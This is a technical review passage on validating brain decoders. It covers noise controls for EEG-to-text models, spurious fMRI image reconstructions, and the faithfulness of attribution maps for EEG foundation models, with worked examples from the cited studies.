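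A decoder may do badly on random numbers just because they are unlike any real recording. Shuffling the pairs of signal and target avoids this problem. Researchers give the trained decoder a real recording from a different trial and compare the output with the original target. If the score stays the same, the decoder did not need the right recording. Zhang and colleagues recommend this test and distinguish it from shuffling the pairs before training, which shows what score the training procedure can reach when there is no link between signal and target to learn.

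For text decoders, these controls mean little unless the decoder also has to generate text from its own previous words. A text generator produces one word at a time, and each word depends on the words before it. Under teacher forcing, researchers supply the correct previous words. If the target is "I would like a cup of tea", a generator that has received "I would like a cup of" can guess "tea" without any brain signal. If it guesses "coffee", it still receives "tea" before it predicts the next word, so mistakes never build up. Teacher forcing is a normal way to train, but in a test it reveals most of the answer, and nobody could supply the correct words for a patient who cannot speak.

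### EEG-to-text models that scored as well on noise

In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo, Yang and colleagues applied these tests to a scalp EEG decoder design that Wang and Ji published in 2022. The recordings came from ZuCo, a public dataset collected while volunteers read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences and an eye tracker followed their gaze. For each word a reader looked at, the decoder receives 840 numbers describing EEG strength in eight frequency bands. An encoder processes these numbers, and then BART, a pretrained language model, generates the sentence.

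Jo and colleagues also tried two other language models, PEGASUS and T5. They trained each model on either EEG or random numbers and tested it on either one, covering all four combinations. They kept the test sentences out of the training data. The table gives the models' BLEU-1 scores for one of two selections of reading tasks. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the correct sentence, with a penalty for short outputs.

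| Language model | Teacher forcing in the test | EEG in training and test | EEG in training, noise in test | Noise in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | no | 13.69 | 13.87 | 14.22 |
| BART | yes | 39.31 | 39.34 | 39.69 |
| PEGASUS | no | 8.47 | 8.58 | 9.06 |
| PEGASUS | yes | 38.18 | 38.30 | 39.17 |
| T5 | no | 16.64 | 15.42 | 15.54 |
| T5 | yes | 43.50 | 43.53 | 43.63 |

For models trained and tested on EEG, teacher forcing multiplied BLEU-1 scores by between about 2.6 (T5) and 4.5 (PEGASUS), although Jo and colleagues describe the gain as at least threefold. Replacing the EEG with noise made almost no difference. Without teacher forcing, T5 scored about one point higher on EEG than on noise, but in the other selection of tasks, a T5 model trained and tested only on noise came within half a point of the one trained and tested on EEG. Each set-up has only one score, so differences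 of this size could be due to chance.

One of the film reviews read "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one." With teacher forcing, the EEG version of BART produced "'s a a bad good movie, but it is it bad bad. one." The version trained and tested on noise produced the same string. Without teacher forcing, the EEG version produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946". The noise version's output also began with "He was", which both versions had probably learned from the Wikipedia sentences.

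These results show that the models had not learned to use the EEG. EEG may still contain information about words, because the fault could lie in the model, the training or the choice of recordings. At least one non-invasive decoder, Brain2Qwerty, passes this kind of test, since its performance drops to near chance on synthetic signals.

### COFETT and its repeated sentences

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, think the problem is the recordings. They first repeated the noise control on ZuCo with eight models. The Wang and Ji design had a BLEU-1 score of 13.75 with EEG and 14.18 with noise. With teacher forcing, the scores were 39.12 and 39.50. They report no statistically significant difference between EEG and noise for any of the eight models, which agrees with the earlier study.

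EEG changes with attention, fatigue and the exact position of the electrodes, so the same sentence can produce quite different signals on two days. In ZuCo, no one reads the same sentence in more than one session, so it is hard for a model to learn which part of the signal stays the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore built COFETT (Corpus OF Eeg-To-Text), a dataset with repeated sentences. Two volunteers, selected from seven for their attention, wore a 128-channel cap on eight days. In each trial they read a short Chinese sentence word by word and then silently recalled it. They repeated one set of sentences four times and another sixteen times.

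COFETT also uses a different scoring method. The model converts the EEG into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, instead of writing a sentence. The score is the correlation between this embedding and that of the correct sentence. EEGPT, the best of the eight models, scored 0.171 with EEG and 0.065 with noise. On ZuCo, it scored 0.070 with EEG and 0.065 with noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that COFETT shows which models use the EEG, and that decoding text from EEG is feasible.

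But the noise scores cast doubt on this comparison. For all eight models, the noise correlation reported for COFETT matches the one for ZuCo to the last digit. The two datasets contain different sentences in different languages, so separate tests should not agree this closely. Zhang and colleagues may have reused the ZuCo noise results, or the table may contain a copying error.

A further experiment compared real EEG with and without repeated sentences, which might have settled the matter. Without repetition, EEGPT's correlation fell from 0.171 to 0.070. However, the BLEU-1 scores for this version of COFETT are within 0.02 points of the ZuCo scores for all eight models, which is just as hard to explain. Confirming the claimed separation requires a noise test that was clearly run on COFETT.

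#### Why a correlation is not a sentence

Even if the separation is real, a correlation of 0.17 is far below what readable text would require. The two lists share about 3% of their variation (0.17 squared). Sentence embeddings also tend to be somewhat similar, so a decoder that always produced an average embedding could correlate positively with every sentence's embedding.

To turn an embedding into text, the decoder chooses the sentence that fits it best. Suppose a volunteer recalls "Today's dinner tasted great", and the decoded embedding has a correlation of 0.17 with that sentence but 0.19 with "She is going to listen to the concert". The decoder will choose the sentence about the concert. COFETT's score does not measure how often this happens. When Zhang and colleagues measured written output without teacher forcing, EEGPT's BLEU-1 score on the repeated sentences was 16.23 with EEG and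 16.04 with noise, and both versions made more word errors than there were words in the correct text.

The scaling experiment used the fifteenth and sixteenth repetitions of sentences as test recordings, and the same sentences could also appear in training. A model could therefore do well by recognising familiar sentences, which is useful for a fixed list of messages but not enough for open conversation. Adding training sentences from outside the test set did not improve performance further.

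Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the EEG signals were, without using a decoder. For the same person at close times, the similarity was 21.7% when the sentence was the same and 21.5% when it was different. On different days, it was 18.3% for the same sentence and 17.7% for different ones. The time of recording affected similarity far more than the sentence did. Zhang and colleagues estimate from a rough linear projection that about 700 repetitions per sentence would bring the correlation to 0.85, the level they find between translations of the same sentence. They note that this ignores diminishing returns.

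### Images with a decoded category and invented details

Image decoders usually have a translator, which turns the brain recording into numbers describing an image, and a generator, which draws a picture from those numbers. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues examined two such methods, Takagi and Nishimoto's and Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser. Both use fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. They also use features from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and a diffusion model that draws realistic pictures.

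Both methods had produced impressive results on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). Shirakawa and colleagues found that its images fall into only about 40 groups, each describable by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". For many test images, the training set contained pictures with the same subject and a similar layout.

They then applied the methods to Deeprecon, a dataset whose test images belong to categories missing from the training set. The outputs still looked realistic but resembled the targets much less. Even when the volunteers had seen plain geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures that looked nothing like the shapes. An older method called iCNN gave faithful results on both datasets. It comes from the same laboratory as the critique, so an independent comparison would be useful, but that connection does not explain why the other two methods failed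 on new kinds of image.

Removing whole categories from the NSD training set had a similar effect. If skiing pictures were removed, for example, the translator had to place recordings of skiing pictures in a group absent from its training data. For many categories its accuracy was 0%, below the 2.5% expected from random guessing among 40 groups. The decoded features had moved into groups that were in the training set.

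The mathematics of the translator explains why. Both methods use linear regression, which predicts the features of a new image as a weighted sum of the N training examples:

predicted features = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Here each y is the feature list of one training image, and the brain recording determines the weights m. If all the training images fall into a few dozen groups, such as giraffes and aeroplanes, the weighted sum will tend to stay near those groups. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, adding more examples of the same groups did not solve the problem, but adding new groups did.

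Suppose a volunteer looks at a giraffe drinking from a pond. The translator may extract only "giraffe" from the brain recording, and the generator may then draw a giraffe standing beside a tree under a blue sky. The tree, the sky and the pose came from what the generator had learned about giraffe pictures, but a viewer can't tell from the image which parts came from the recording.

#### Scores that hide the division

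A common score, pairwise identification, asks whether a reconstruction is closer to the correct image than to another test image. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories, and the decoder recognises the category perfectly but nothing else about the image. It will win every comparison with another category and half of those within the same category:

accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × 1

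This gives 75% for two categories and 95% for ten, so a decoder can score high without recovering any detail.

A better test compares several kinds of mismatch. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring neural dependence, which is how far the score falls when researchers replace the right recording with a wrong one. In an invented example, a giraffe picture scores 0.60 with the right recording, 0.30 with a recording of an aeroplane and 0.58 with a recording of a different giraffe. The drop of 0.30 with the aeroplane recording means that the picture depends on the category in the recording. The score drops by only 0.02 with the other giraffe, so hardly anything else about this particular giraffe came through. Nobody has yet validated the measure on independent data, but researchers can compute it from existing recordings. Of ten imagery studies that Zhang and colleagues checked, one reported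 a baseline of this kind in full and five reported part of one.

Choosing the best of several outputs can produce convincing results even when the brain data carries no information about the image. For each test image, Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures and showed the one most similar to the target. As a control, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the values of each voxel (a small block of brain tissue) among the test images, which destroyed the information in the brain data. They still obtained convincing results when they generated five pictures and selected the best in the same way. If one picture in four happens to resemble the target, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The selection also requires the target, which a device in real use would not have.

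The critique applies more strongly to Takagi and Nishimoto's method than to Brain-Diffuser. In results compiled by Zhang and colleagues, human raters saw two reconstructions by the same method, one from the right recording and one from a different recording, and chose the better match. They were right 80% of the time for Brain-Diffuser and 49.6% for Takagi and Nishimoto's method, which is no better than chance. Brain-Diffuser's pictures clearly depend on the brain signal, though the raters may have recognised little more than the category.

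### A disputed result on imagined pictures

Reconstructions of imagined pictures are harder to check because nobody else can see what the volunteer imagined. Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima (2024) used fMRI recordings of people recalling pictures they had memorised. They reported that their reconstructions identified the right picture out of two 75.3% of the time, compared with 50.3% for iCNN.

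The laboratory behind iCNN reran their published code. In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) object mainly to the scoring. The method adjusts a picture until its features match those decoded from the brain, and the evaluation then scored the picture on those same features. To show the effect, they produced pictures from decoded CLIP features alone. These looked quite unlike the targets, but the right target could still be identified about 75% of the time when CLIP was also the measure. Identification was close to chance when measured by pixel correlation, which compares the brightness of corresponding points.

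Pixel correlation is a harsh test, however. The review by Zhang and colleagues reports that it correctly identified 51.9% of the imagined shapes that iCNN reconstructed, while human judges identified 83.2%. A picture can therefore score near chance and still visibly resemble its target, so the 75% depends on the choice of measure.

The reanalysis makes other criticisms that don't depend on pixel correlation. The original paper's main figures showed reconstructions for only one of three participants. Those for the other two were in the supplement and were visibly worse. Removing the two main innovations, the CLIP features and a random sampling step, made no consistent difference by several independent measures. The sampling step changed pixel values by only about 5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255. The reanalysis also failed to reproduce the quality of the published examples. This could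 mean that those examples were chosen selectively, but it doesn't prove it, since the code contains randomness that the laboratory could not fully control.

Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima argue in an undated *FAQ (English)* that their comparison is fair because it scores each method with the similarity measure that method was built on. They say they left out human ratings because the results would vary with the raters, and add that the journal's reviewers did not ask for any. The FAQ doesn't mention the reanalysis. Its fairness argument also doesn't answer the main objection, because a method can match its own features well and still produce the wrong image. Blind human ratings of randomly chosen reconstructions would be the most useful next step.

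### What a passed control allows someone to claim

If a decoder scores clearly higher with the right recordings than with noise or mismatched ones, its output depends on those recordings. But the scores are averages over many trials, so they only show this for the system as a whole. Suppose a speech decoder bases 70 of 100 sentences on the signal and generates the other 30 without it. It will pass a noise control easily, but a user reading one sentence can't tell whether it came from the signal. The same limit applies to a language model that writes clinical reports from EEG.

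If a decoder performs better on real recordings than on noise, that does not prove the information came from the brain. Recordings also contain traces of blinks and muscle activity, and replacing a recording with noise removes those too. Researchers therefore need controls that remove each of these sources separately.

Results from averaged recordings may not carry over to everyday use. Zhang and colleagues compare imagery scores that all combine several trials of the same picture, whereas a person using a device in real time produces each signal once. They expect the generator to contribute a larger share of the output when it has only that single signal. They also conclude that generated pictures of mental imagery are unsuitable as evidence of what someone remembered or intended. If a patient cannot respond, a convincing picture could be mistaken for a sign of awareness, or a failed one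 for a sign that the patient is unaware.

Developers could adapt the controls to single outputs by running the generator several times on the same recording and then on mismatched ones. Details that change between runs on the same recording, such as the tree beside the giraffe, probably come from the generator, as do details that appear regardless of the recording. Shirakawa and colleagues similarly note in their reanalysis that proper sampling could have shown how uncertain each reconstruction was. A detail that recurs with the same recording but not with mismatched ones depends on the recording. It may still be wrong, because a decoder can interpret a real signal incorrectly.

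## Maps of the channels, moments and frequencies a decoder relied on

A noise control can show that a decoder depends on its recordings, but not which part of a recording it used. Attribution maps are meant to identify that part. For EEG decoders, researchers usually draw the channel scores as coloured patches on an outline of the head, which readers can easily mistake for a picture of brain activity.

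### Weights and patterns in linear decoders

A linear decoder multiplies each channel by a weight and adds the results. As the earlier example of x₁ − x₂ showed, a channel can have a large weight solely because the decoder uses it to cancel noise. Statisticians call such a channel a suppressor variable. It has no relation to what the decoder predicts, yet including it improves the prediction.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe the problem and a remedy in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They warn that a surgeon who used a decoder's weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss what should be removed.

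Their numerical example has two channels and two classes, such as imagined movements of the left and right hand. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other. Channel 2 averages 0 in both, so it contains no information about the class. Within each class, the noise has a variance of 1.02 on channel 1 and 0.15 on channel 2. The covariance is −0.30, so noise that raises channel 1 tends to lower channel 2.

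The best linear decoder computes

ŝ = x₁ + 2x₂

Adding 2x₂ to x₁ leaves the difference between the classes unchanged and reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. The sum has a correlation of 0.92 with the true class, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone. Channel 2 has twice the weight of channel 1, although it carries no class information.

Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the decoded signal appears in each channel. For a decoder with one output, the formula is

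a = Σₓw / var(ŝ)

Here w is the list of weights, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels and var(ŝ) is the variance of the output. Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one channel and the output, divided by that variance. If both classes are equally common, the difference between them adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of channel 1, which becomes 3.27. This gives:

- channel 1: 3.27 × 1 + (−0.30) × 2 = 2.67
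- channel 2: (−0.30) × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The variance of the output is also 2.67, so the pattern is 1 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2.

| | Difference between class averages | Weight | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The conversion is still in use. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies it to an intracranial speech decoder, and *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to MEG.

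A pattern describes the decoder less accurately than the weights do, although it is a better guide to where the signal appears. If the electrode for channel 2 failed, the correlation with the true class would drop back to 0.83, but a technician who looked only at the pattern would think the electrode unimportant. For ordinary least-squares decoders, Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern matches the covariance between each channel and the correct answer, which anyone can compute without training a decoder. A pattern also doesn't prove that a signal comes from the brain, because blinks would appear in it too.

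Most methods for explaining neural networks also assign importance to suppressor variables. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), gradient-based scores and layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to the weights when the model is linear. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically related to the target, and finds that many popular methods do badly by this standard. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that keeping only the highest scores usually doesn't help. In the example above, the suppressor would rank first.

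This is a fault if the map is meant to locate the brain signal, but not if it is meant to describe the decoder, which does use channel 2.

### How to map a neural network

A neural network has no single list of weights to read, so developers must compute scores for each recording. One second of EEG from 64 channels at 160 samples per second contains 10,240 numbers, and a map can give each of them a score. Adding the scores over time gives a map of channels, and adding them over channels gives a map of moments. Positive and negative scores can cancel in these sums, so a channel that mattered in opposite ways at two moments may seem unimportant.

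Occlusion masks one part of the recording and measures how much the output changes. If a decoder gives "left hand" a probability of 0.85, and replacing one channel with a flat line lowers this to 0.60, that channel scores 0.25. The method needs no access to the inside of the network, but it can miss redundant information. Neighbouring EEG electrodes record similar voltages, so masking either of two neighbours may change nothing even if masking both would ruin the prediction.

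Integrated gradients compares the recording x with a baseline x′, such as a flat signal. It moves from the baseline to the recording in small steps and measures at each step how sensitive the output f is to each input value:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average sensitivity along the path, and the factor in front is the change in that input value. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between the recording and the baseline.

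The path matters when a network's response levels off. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with an input value from 0 to 1, then stays constant, and the input's value in the recording is 3. A saliency map uses only the sensitivity at the recording itself, so it gives this input a score of 0. Along the path from 0 to 3, the sensitivity is 1 for the first third and 0 afterwards, so integrated gradients gives a score of 3 × ⅓ = 1, which is how much the output rose.

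Integrated gradients can give large scores to suppressors, channels that a decoder uses only to cancel noise. For example, a decoder might compute x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is a signal of 1 plus noise of 4, and x₂ is the same noise alone. With a baseline of zero, the scores are +5 for x₁ and −4 for x₂. These correctly add up to the output of 1, but most of their magnitude comes from noise that the decoder cancelled.

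With a suitable baseline, the method can also map frequencies. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) uses as its baseline the same recording with one frequency band filtered out of one channel. Because the scores add up to the difference in output between the recording and the baseline, the total for that band and channel equals the change caused by the filter. The frequency map is therefore a form of occlusion, and it depends on how the decoder responds to filtered EEG.

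Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. Each unit of the network passes its score, called relevance, to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activity of unit j and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second. The procedure repeats until the relevance reaches the individual EEG samples.

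Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs extra rules for transformers, the type of network behind most recent EEG models, because their attention layers multiply signals together. These rules don't always work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) tested six EEG foundation models, which are networks pre-trained on large collections of unlabelled recordings. They found LRP numerically unstable for two of the six, so for those two they multiplied each input value by its gradient instead.

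Another common method, Grad-CAM, takes its scores from a late layer of the network and stretches them to the size of the recording. If the network has merged neighbouring moments or mixed the channels by that layer, stretching the scores cannot separate them again.

### Three tests of a map

The deletion test described earlier for *Cortical-SSM* becomes more informative if researchers also remove features in random order. Ma and Wang summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

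AOPC = (1/K) × Σₖ [F(0) − F(k)]

F(0) is the average output for the intact recordings, and F(k) is the average after removing the k highest-ranked features, for k from 1 to K. In an invented example, removing the top three channels one by one lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. The drops from F(0) are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, so the AOPC, which is their mean, is about 0.47. If removing random channels gives drops of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the random AOPC is about 0.12, which is 0.35 lower than the AOPC for the ranking.

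Both figures depend on how the decoder handles damaged input. Širca and colleagues dropped each channel with a probability of one half. When they replaced the dropped channels with zeros, the accuracy of a model called BrainOmni fell by 12.8 percentage points. When they instead removed the same proportion of channels from the input, it fell by 2.4 points. Another model, NeuroRVQ, lost 11.9 points when channels were zeroed and 4.8 when they were removed. Both methods removed a comparable amount of information, so much of the fall with zeros occurred because the models had not learned to handle flat lines.

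Random removal corrects for part of the problem, because randomly masked recordings look unnatural too, but it can't correct for a decoder that reacts more strongly to a flat line at some electrodes than at others.

Agreement between methods is easier to measure because it needs no masking. Researchers rank the channels by each method and correlate the rankings. But related methods can share the same mistake. In Ma and Wang's results for the BIOT model on abnormal recordings, GradientSHAP, a variant of integrated gradients, largely agreed with the other methods (average correlation 0.675) but had almost no correlation with the measured effect of masking each channel (−0.021).

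#### Simulated recordings with a known answer

Researchers can check a map against a known correct answer if they simulate the data. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) placed artificial signals at chosen points in a model of the head and added noise. They trained convolutional networks to tell apart signals that differed in timing, frequency or location, then compared twelve kinds of map with the features they had built into the signals. With the least noise, the networks classified the signals correctly at least 98% of the time.

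They also applied the randomisation check described earlier, using networks with random weights and networks trained on random labels.

DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a baseline input, did best overall. LRP and input multiplied by gradient did almost as well. Saliency maps, the most common choice in the EEG studies that Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal reviewed, often highlighted the right features but looked much the same after randomisation. Grad-CAM was the most accurate for location when noise was moderate, but among the worst for timing.

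The failure of saliency maps is specific to this setting. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists them among the methods that passed randomisation checks in earlier work, and notes that such results depend on the implementation, network and dataset. The comparison used only one convolutional design and did not include integrated gradients.

Even in a simulation, the correct answer used to score a map describes the signal rather than what the decoder relied on. A network may need only the first half of a brain response to identify it, and a faithful map would then score lower for ignoring the second half. The location test also compares each map with how the signal spreads over the scalp, so a map that correctly highlights a channel the decoder uses to cancel noise would score worse. This may partly explain why Grad-CAM beat DeepLIFT on that test.

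Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, trained LaBraM, an EEG foundation model, to detect heartbeats in real recordings. The electrodes that should matter for this task are nearly known, because the heart's electrical field on the scalp is strongest at the electrodes closest to the heart. LRP concentrated the relevance at Iz, the lowest electrode at the back of the head and the closest to the heart in their set-up. However, the sign of the scores flipped between training runs, so a map's colours could reverse while the highlighted electrode stayed the same.

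### What EEG-Xplain found

EEG-Xplain is the broadest recent comparison of attribution maps for EEG foundation models. Ma and Wang applied six methods to five models and three datasets:

- Mumtaz2016, with recordings of 34 people with major depression and 30 healthy people at rest;
- TUAB, with clinical recordings labelled normal or abnormal;
- TUEV, with short events such as epileptic discharges.

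The main score is the rank correlation between two rankings of the channels. The first ranks them by the map, averaged over many recordings. The second ranks them by how much the output falls, on average, when each channel is masked alone. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model and class | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
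| CBraMod, healthy (Mumtaz2016) | 0.981 | 0.947 | −0.339 |
| CBraMod, depression (Mumtaz2016) | 0.972 | 0.877 | 0.702 |
| EEGMamba, healthy (Mumtaz2016) | 0.532 | 0.911 | −0.332 |
| CBraMod, abnormal (TUAB) | 0.979 | 0.991 | 0.465 |
| LaBraM, normal (TUAB) | −0.146 | 0.720 | 0.384 |
| LaBraM, abnormal (TUAB) | 0.551 | 0.627 | 0.256 |
| BIOT, normal (TUAB) | −0.350 | −0.412 | 0.653 |
| BIOT, abnormal (TUAB) | 0.094 | 0.762 | 0.450 |

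The choice of method can completely change the channel ranking. For CBraMod and healthy people, integrated gradients ranked the channels almost exactly as the masking test did, while Grad-CAM tended toward the opposite order. No method was reliable for every model. On TUAB, only 3 of LaBraM's 12 correlations and 2 of BIOT's were statistically significant. Testing integrated gradients on CBraMod would therefore not have justified trusting it on BIOT.

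Ma and Wang suggest that LaBraM and BIOT may have learned the TUAB task less well, arguing that a map can be faithful only if the model has learned meaningful spatial patterns. This is not convincing, because even a poor decoder computes its output from something in the recording, and a faithful map should show what that is. Redundancy between neighbouring electrodes is another possible explanation for the low faithfulness. If masking any single channel barely changes the output, the order of these small changes is mostly chance, and no map can match it well.

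#### How much the correlations prove

The analysis covers only correct predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.7. It is therefore a poor guide to oversight, where wrong or doubtful predictions matter most. A depression classifier might use activity at the back of the head when it is right and muscle noise when it is wrong. Its maps could pass the test without anyone having checked a map for a wrong prediction.

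The correlations also compare averages, so a high value does not show that any one patient's map is faithful. For TUAB, the table caption lists one person per class. If the results come from many segments of those two people's recordings, they are weak evidence of how well the maps would work for other patients.

Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it scores a channel by masking it, which the test also does. A high correlation therefore mainly shows that two similar measurements agree. Ma and Wang still recommend occlusion for LaBraM, EEGPT and BIOT on TUAB, although its correlation for BIOT's normal recordings was −0.412. Integrated gradients doesn't mask single channels, so its results are more informative.

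The test replaces a channel with its mean, which produces a flat line much like the zeros Širca and colleagues used. A high correlation may therefore mean that the map predicts how the model reacts to flat lines. Ma and Wang could check this for LaBraM by removing channels instead of masking them, since LaBraM accepts recordings with missing channels.

The evidence for maps of moments is weaker. For TUEV, three of the five models divided each recording into only five segments. SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to many combinations of other features, ranked the segments for EEGMamba in exactly the same order as the masking test. Ma and Wang mark this result as significant at p < 0.001, but five segments have only 120 possible orders, so a random ranking would match perfectly about 0.8% of the time and the true p-value cannot be that low.

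Occlusion had a correlation of −0.700 with the masking test for CBraMod's time segments, even though the two procedures are nearly the same. With only five segments, this could be chance. The result could also depend on what replaces a masked segment, since the test uses random noise and occlusion may use something else.

### Eye movements, electrode faults and recording order

Maps are most useful when they reveal a shortcut, a signal that predicts the label without being the brain activity of interest. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal report that over 60% of deep-learning studies of EEG don't deal with artefacts, the parts of a recording that come from outside the brain. Many decoders could therefore learn to use artefacts as shortcuts.

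Common artefacts have recognisable locations and frequencies, which *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) describes:

- Blinks often reach 100 to 200 microvolts at the front of the head.
- Sideways eye movements are prominent at the temples and affect frequencies up to about 20 Hz.
- Muscles of the face, neck and scalp produce broad noise from about 20 Hz upwards.
- Sweat distorts the lowest frequencies and can shift the whole signal up or down.
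- Moving cables cause irregular noise across many frequencies.

A widely used public dataset shows how a map can expose such a shortcut. Volunteers closed their left or right fist, or imagined doing so, when a target appeared on that side of a screen. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained LaBraM on these recordings in several ways. Only two of the five runs that fine-tuned the whole pre-trained model worked well on new people, with accuracy above 70%. The maps from the runs that failed were often concentrated around the eyes, probably because the volunteers had looked towards the target.

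The successful runs had more convincing maps, with relevance on the sides of the head. But the outermost electrodes were closer to areas linked with eye movements than to the hand area, so these models may also have used eye-related activity.

Širca and colleagues found evidence of the same problem without using a map. They masked either the electrodes where they expected the task signal or a control region where they expected none. On this dataset, most models lost more accuracy when the control region was masked. They attribute this to eye movements and left the dataset out of their own maps.

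In *Towards Optimising EEG Decoding using Post-hoc Explanations and Domain Knowledge*, Rajpura and Meena (2024) trained decoders on different sets of channels from the same dataset, using 16 participants for whom decoding worked reasonably well. Average accuracy was 72.60% with all 64 channels and 70.85% with 21 channels near the motor cortex. That difference was not statistically significant, but the Grad-CAM maps looked very different, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. Training only on the 17 channels that Grad-CAM ranked highest gave 66.63%, so a map's highest-ranked channels are not a safe guide to which electrodes to keep. The lower accuracy doesn't prove that the original map was unfaithful, because a retrained decoder can use different features.

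The thesis *Developing Explainable Deep Learning Models Using EEG for Brain Machine Interface Systems* reports that blink artefacts significantly changed a convolutional network's performance when they appeared in at least half of the trials, whether or not they were more common in one class.

The thesis also uses maps to argue that its decoder is sound. The decoder detected when a person wearing an exoskeleton was losing balance. The brain responded after about 75 milliseconds, and the muscle response peaked at about 180. Grad-CAM indicated that the network used the brain response. The early timing is a good argument against muscle artefacts, but Grad-CAM located signals poorly in time in the simulations, so it is a weak tool for separating events 100 milliseconds apart.

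Electrode faults are harder to recognise because they can occur anywhere. Suppose a hospital records most of its epilepsy patients with a headset that has one loose electrode. A classifier could learn that noise on this electrode means "abnormal". The map would probably show one bright electrode among dark neighbours. This pattern is unusual for brain activity, which the skull spreads over several electrodes, so it would be a reason to inspect the headset. It would not prove a fault, because a decoder can also rely on just one of several similar channels.

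Reliance on recording order is even harder to detect from a map of channels. If a researcher records all the left-hand trials before all the right-hand trials, sweat and drying electrode gel may slowly shift the signal, and a decoder could separate the classes by this drift alone. The map of channels might spread over the whole head, or by chance peak over the motor cortex. A map of frequencies would be more useful, because strong reliance on the lowest frequencies would suggest drift. The surest check is to test the decoder on a session recorded in the reverse order, where it should do worse than chance if it relies on drift.

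### Agreement with textbook physiology

Researchers often defend a decoder by showing that its maps highlight the expected brain regions. In their work on depression, Ma and Wang count six electrodes as clinically relevant, including Fp1 and Fp2 on the forehead, and cite the presence of such electrodes in the top five as evidence of clinical consistency. But Fp1 and Fp2 sit just above the eyes, so if the patients blinked more than the healthy volunteers, a classifier that detected blinks would pass the same check.

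The check is also easy to pass by chance, because six of the 19 electrodes count as relevant to depression and five electrodes drawn at random would include between one and two of them on average. Ma and Wang are more careful about high frequencies. Their map for healthy people showed strong, widespread reliance on activity between 30 and 45 Hz, which they say probably includes signals from muscles and small eye movements.

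In *Explainability of Recurrent Neural Networks for Enhancing P300-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Oliva, Changoluisa and colleagues (2026) treat agreement with physiology as confirmation. Their decoder detects the P300, a voltage change about 300 milliseconds after a person sees the image they are waiting for. They rank the electrodes by adding up the absolute values of the weights between each electrode and the network's first layer. Haufe and colleagues' warning applies here, since an electrode that only helps to cancel noise can have large weights. These weights also leave out the network's later layers. Oliva and colleagues' second map, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, is better because it covers the whole computation, but its match with the expected time and place of the P300 is still only evidence that the map is plausible.

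Širca and colleagues call a plausible map necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy decoding. This is a reasonable requirement for a decoder, but it shouldn't be used to judge whether a map is faithful. If a decoder relies on blinks, a faithful map will look implausible, and a developer who rejects it for that reason will miss the decoder's flaw. Tests of faithfulness, whether they mask the input or change the network's internal activity, therefore have to come before any comparison with textbook neuroscience.

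Even a faithful map doesn't show what the highlighted electrodes were recording. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues also trained LaBraM to detect how excited people felt in virtual reality, and it was about 55% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps repeatedly highlighted electrodes over the part of the brain that controls movement. Participants had reported their feelings by moving a thumb, so the model may have detected that movement. However, the same electrodes did not stand out when the model predicted how pleasant the experience was, although participants used the same thumb movements for that rating. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues therefore suggest, as a hypothesis for future experiments, that excitement may prepare the body to move.

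## Changing a decoder's internal activity to test an explanation

An attribution map scores parts of a recording. Other explanations concern the inside of the decoder, for example that a certain group of units (the computing elements of an artificial network, often called neurons) represents the closing of the lips. Researchers can test such an explanation by changing the activity of those units while the decoder runs and measuring the effect on the output.

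### Information a network contains and information it uses

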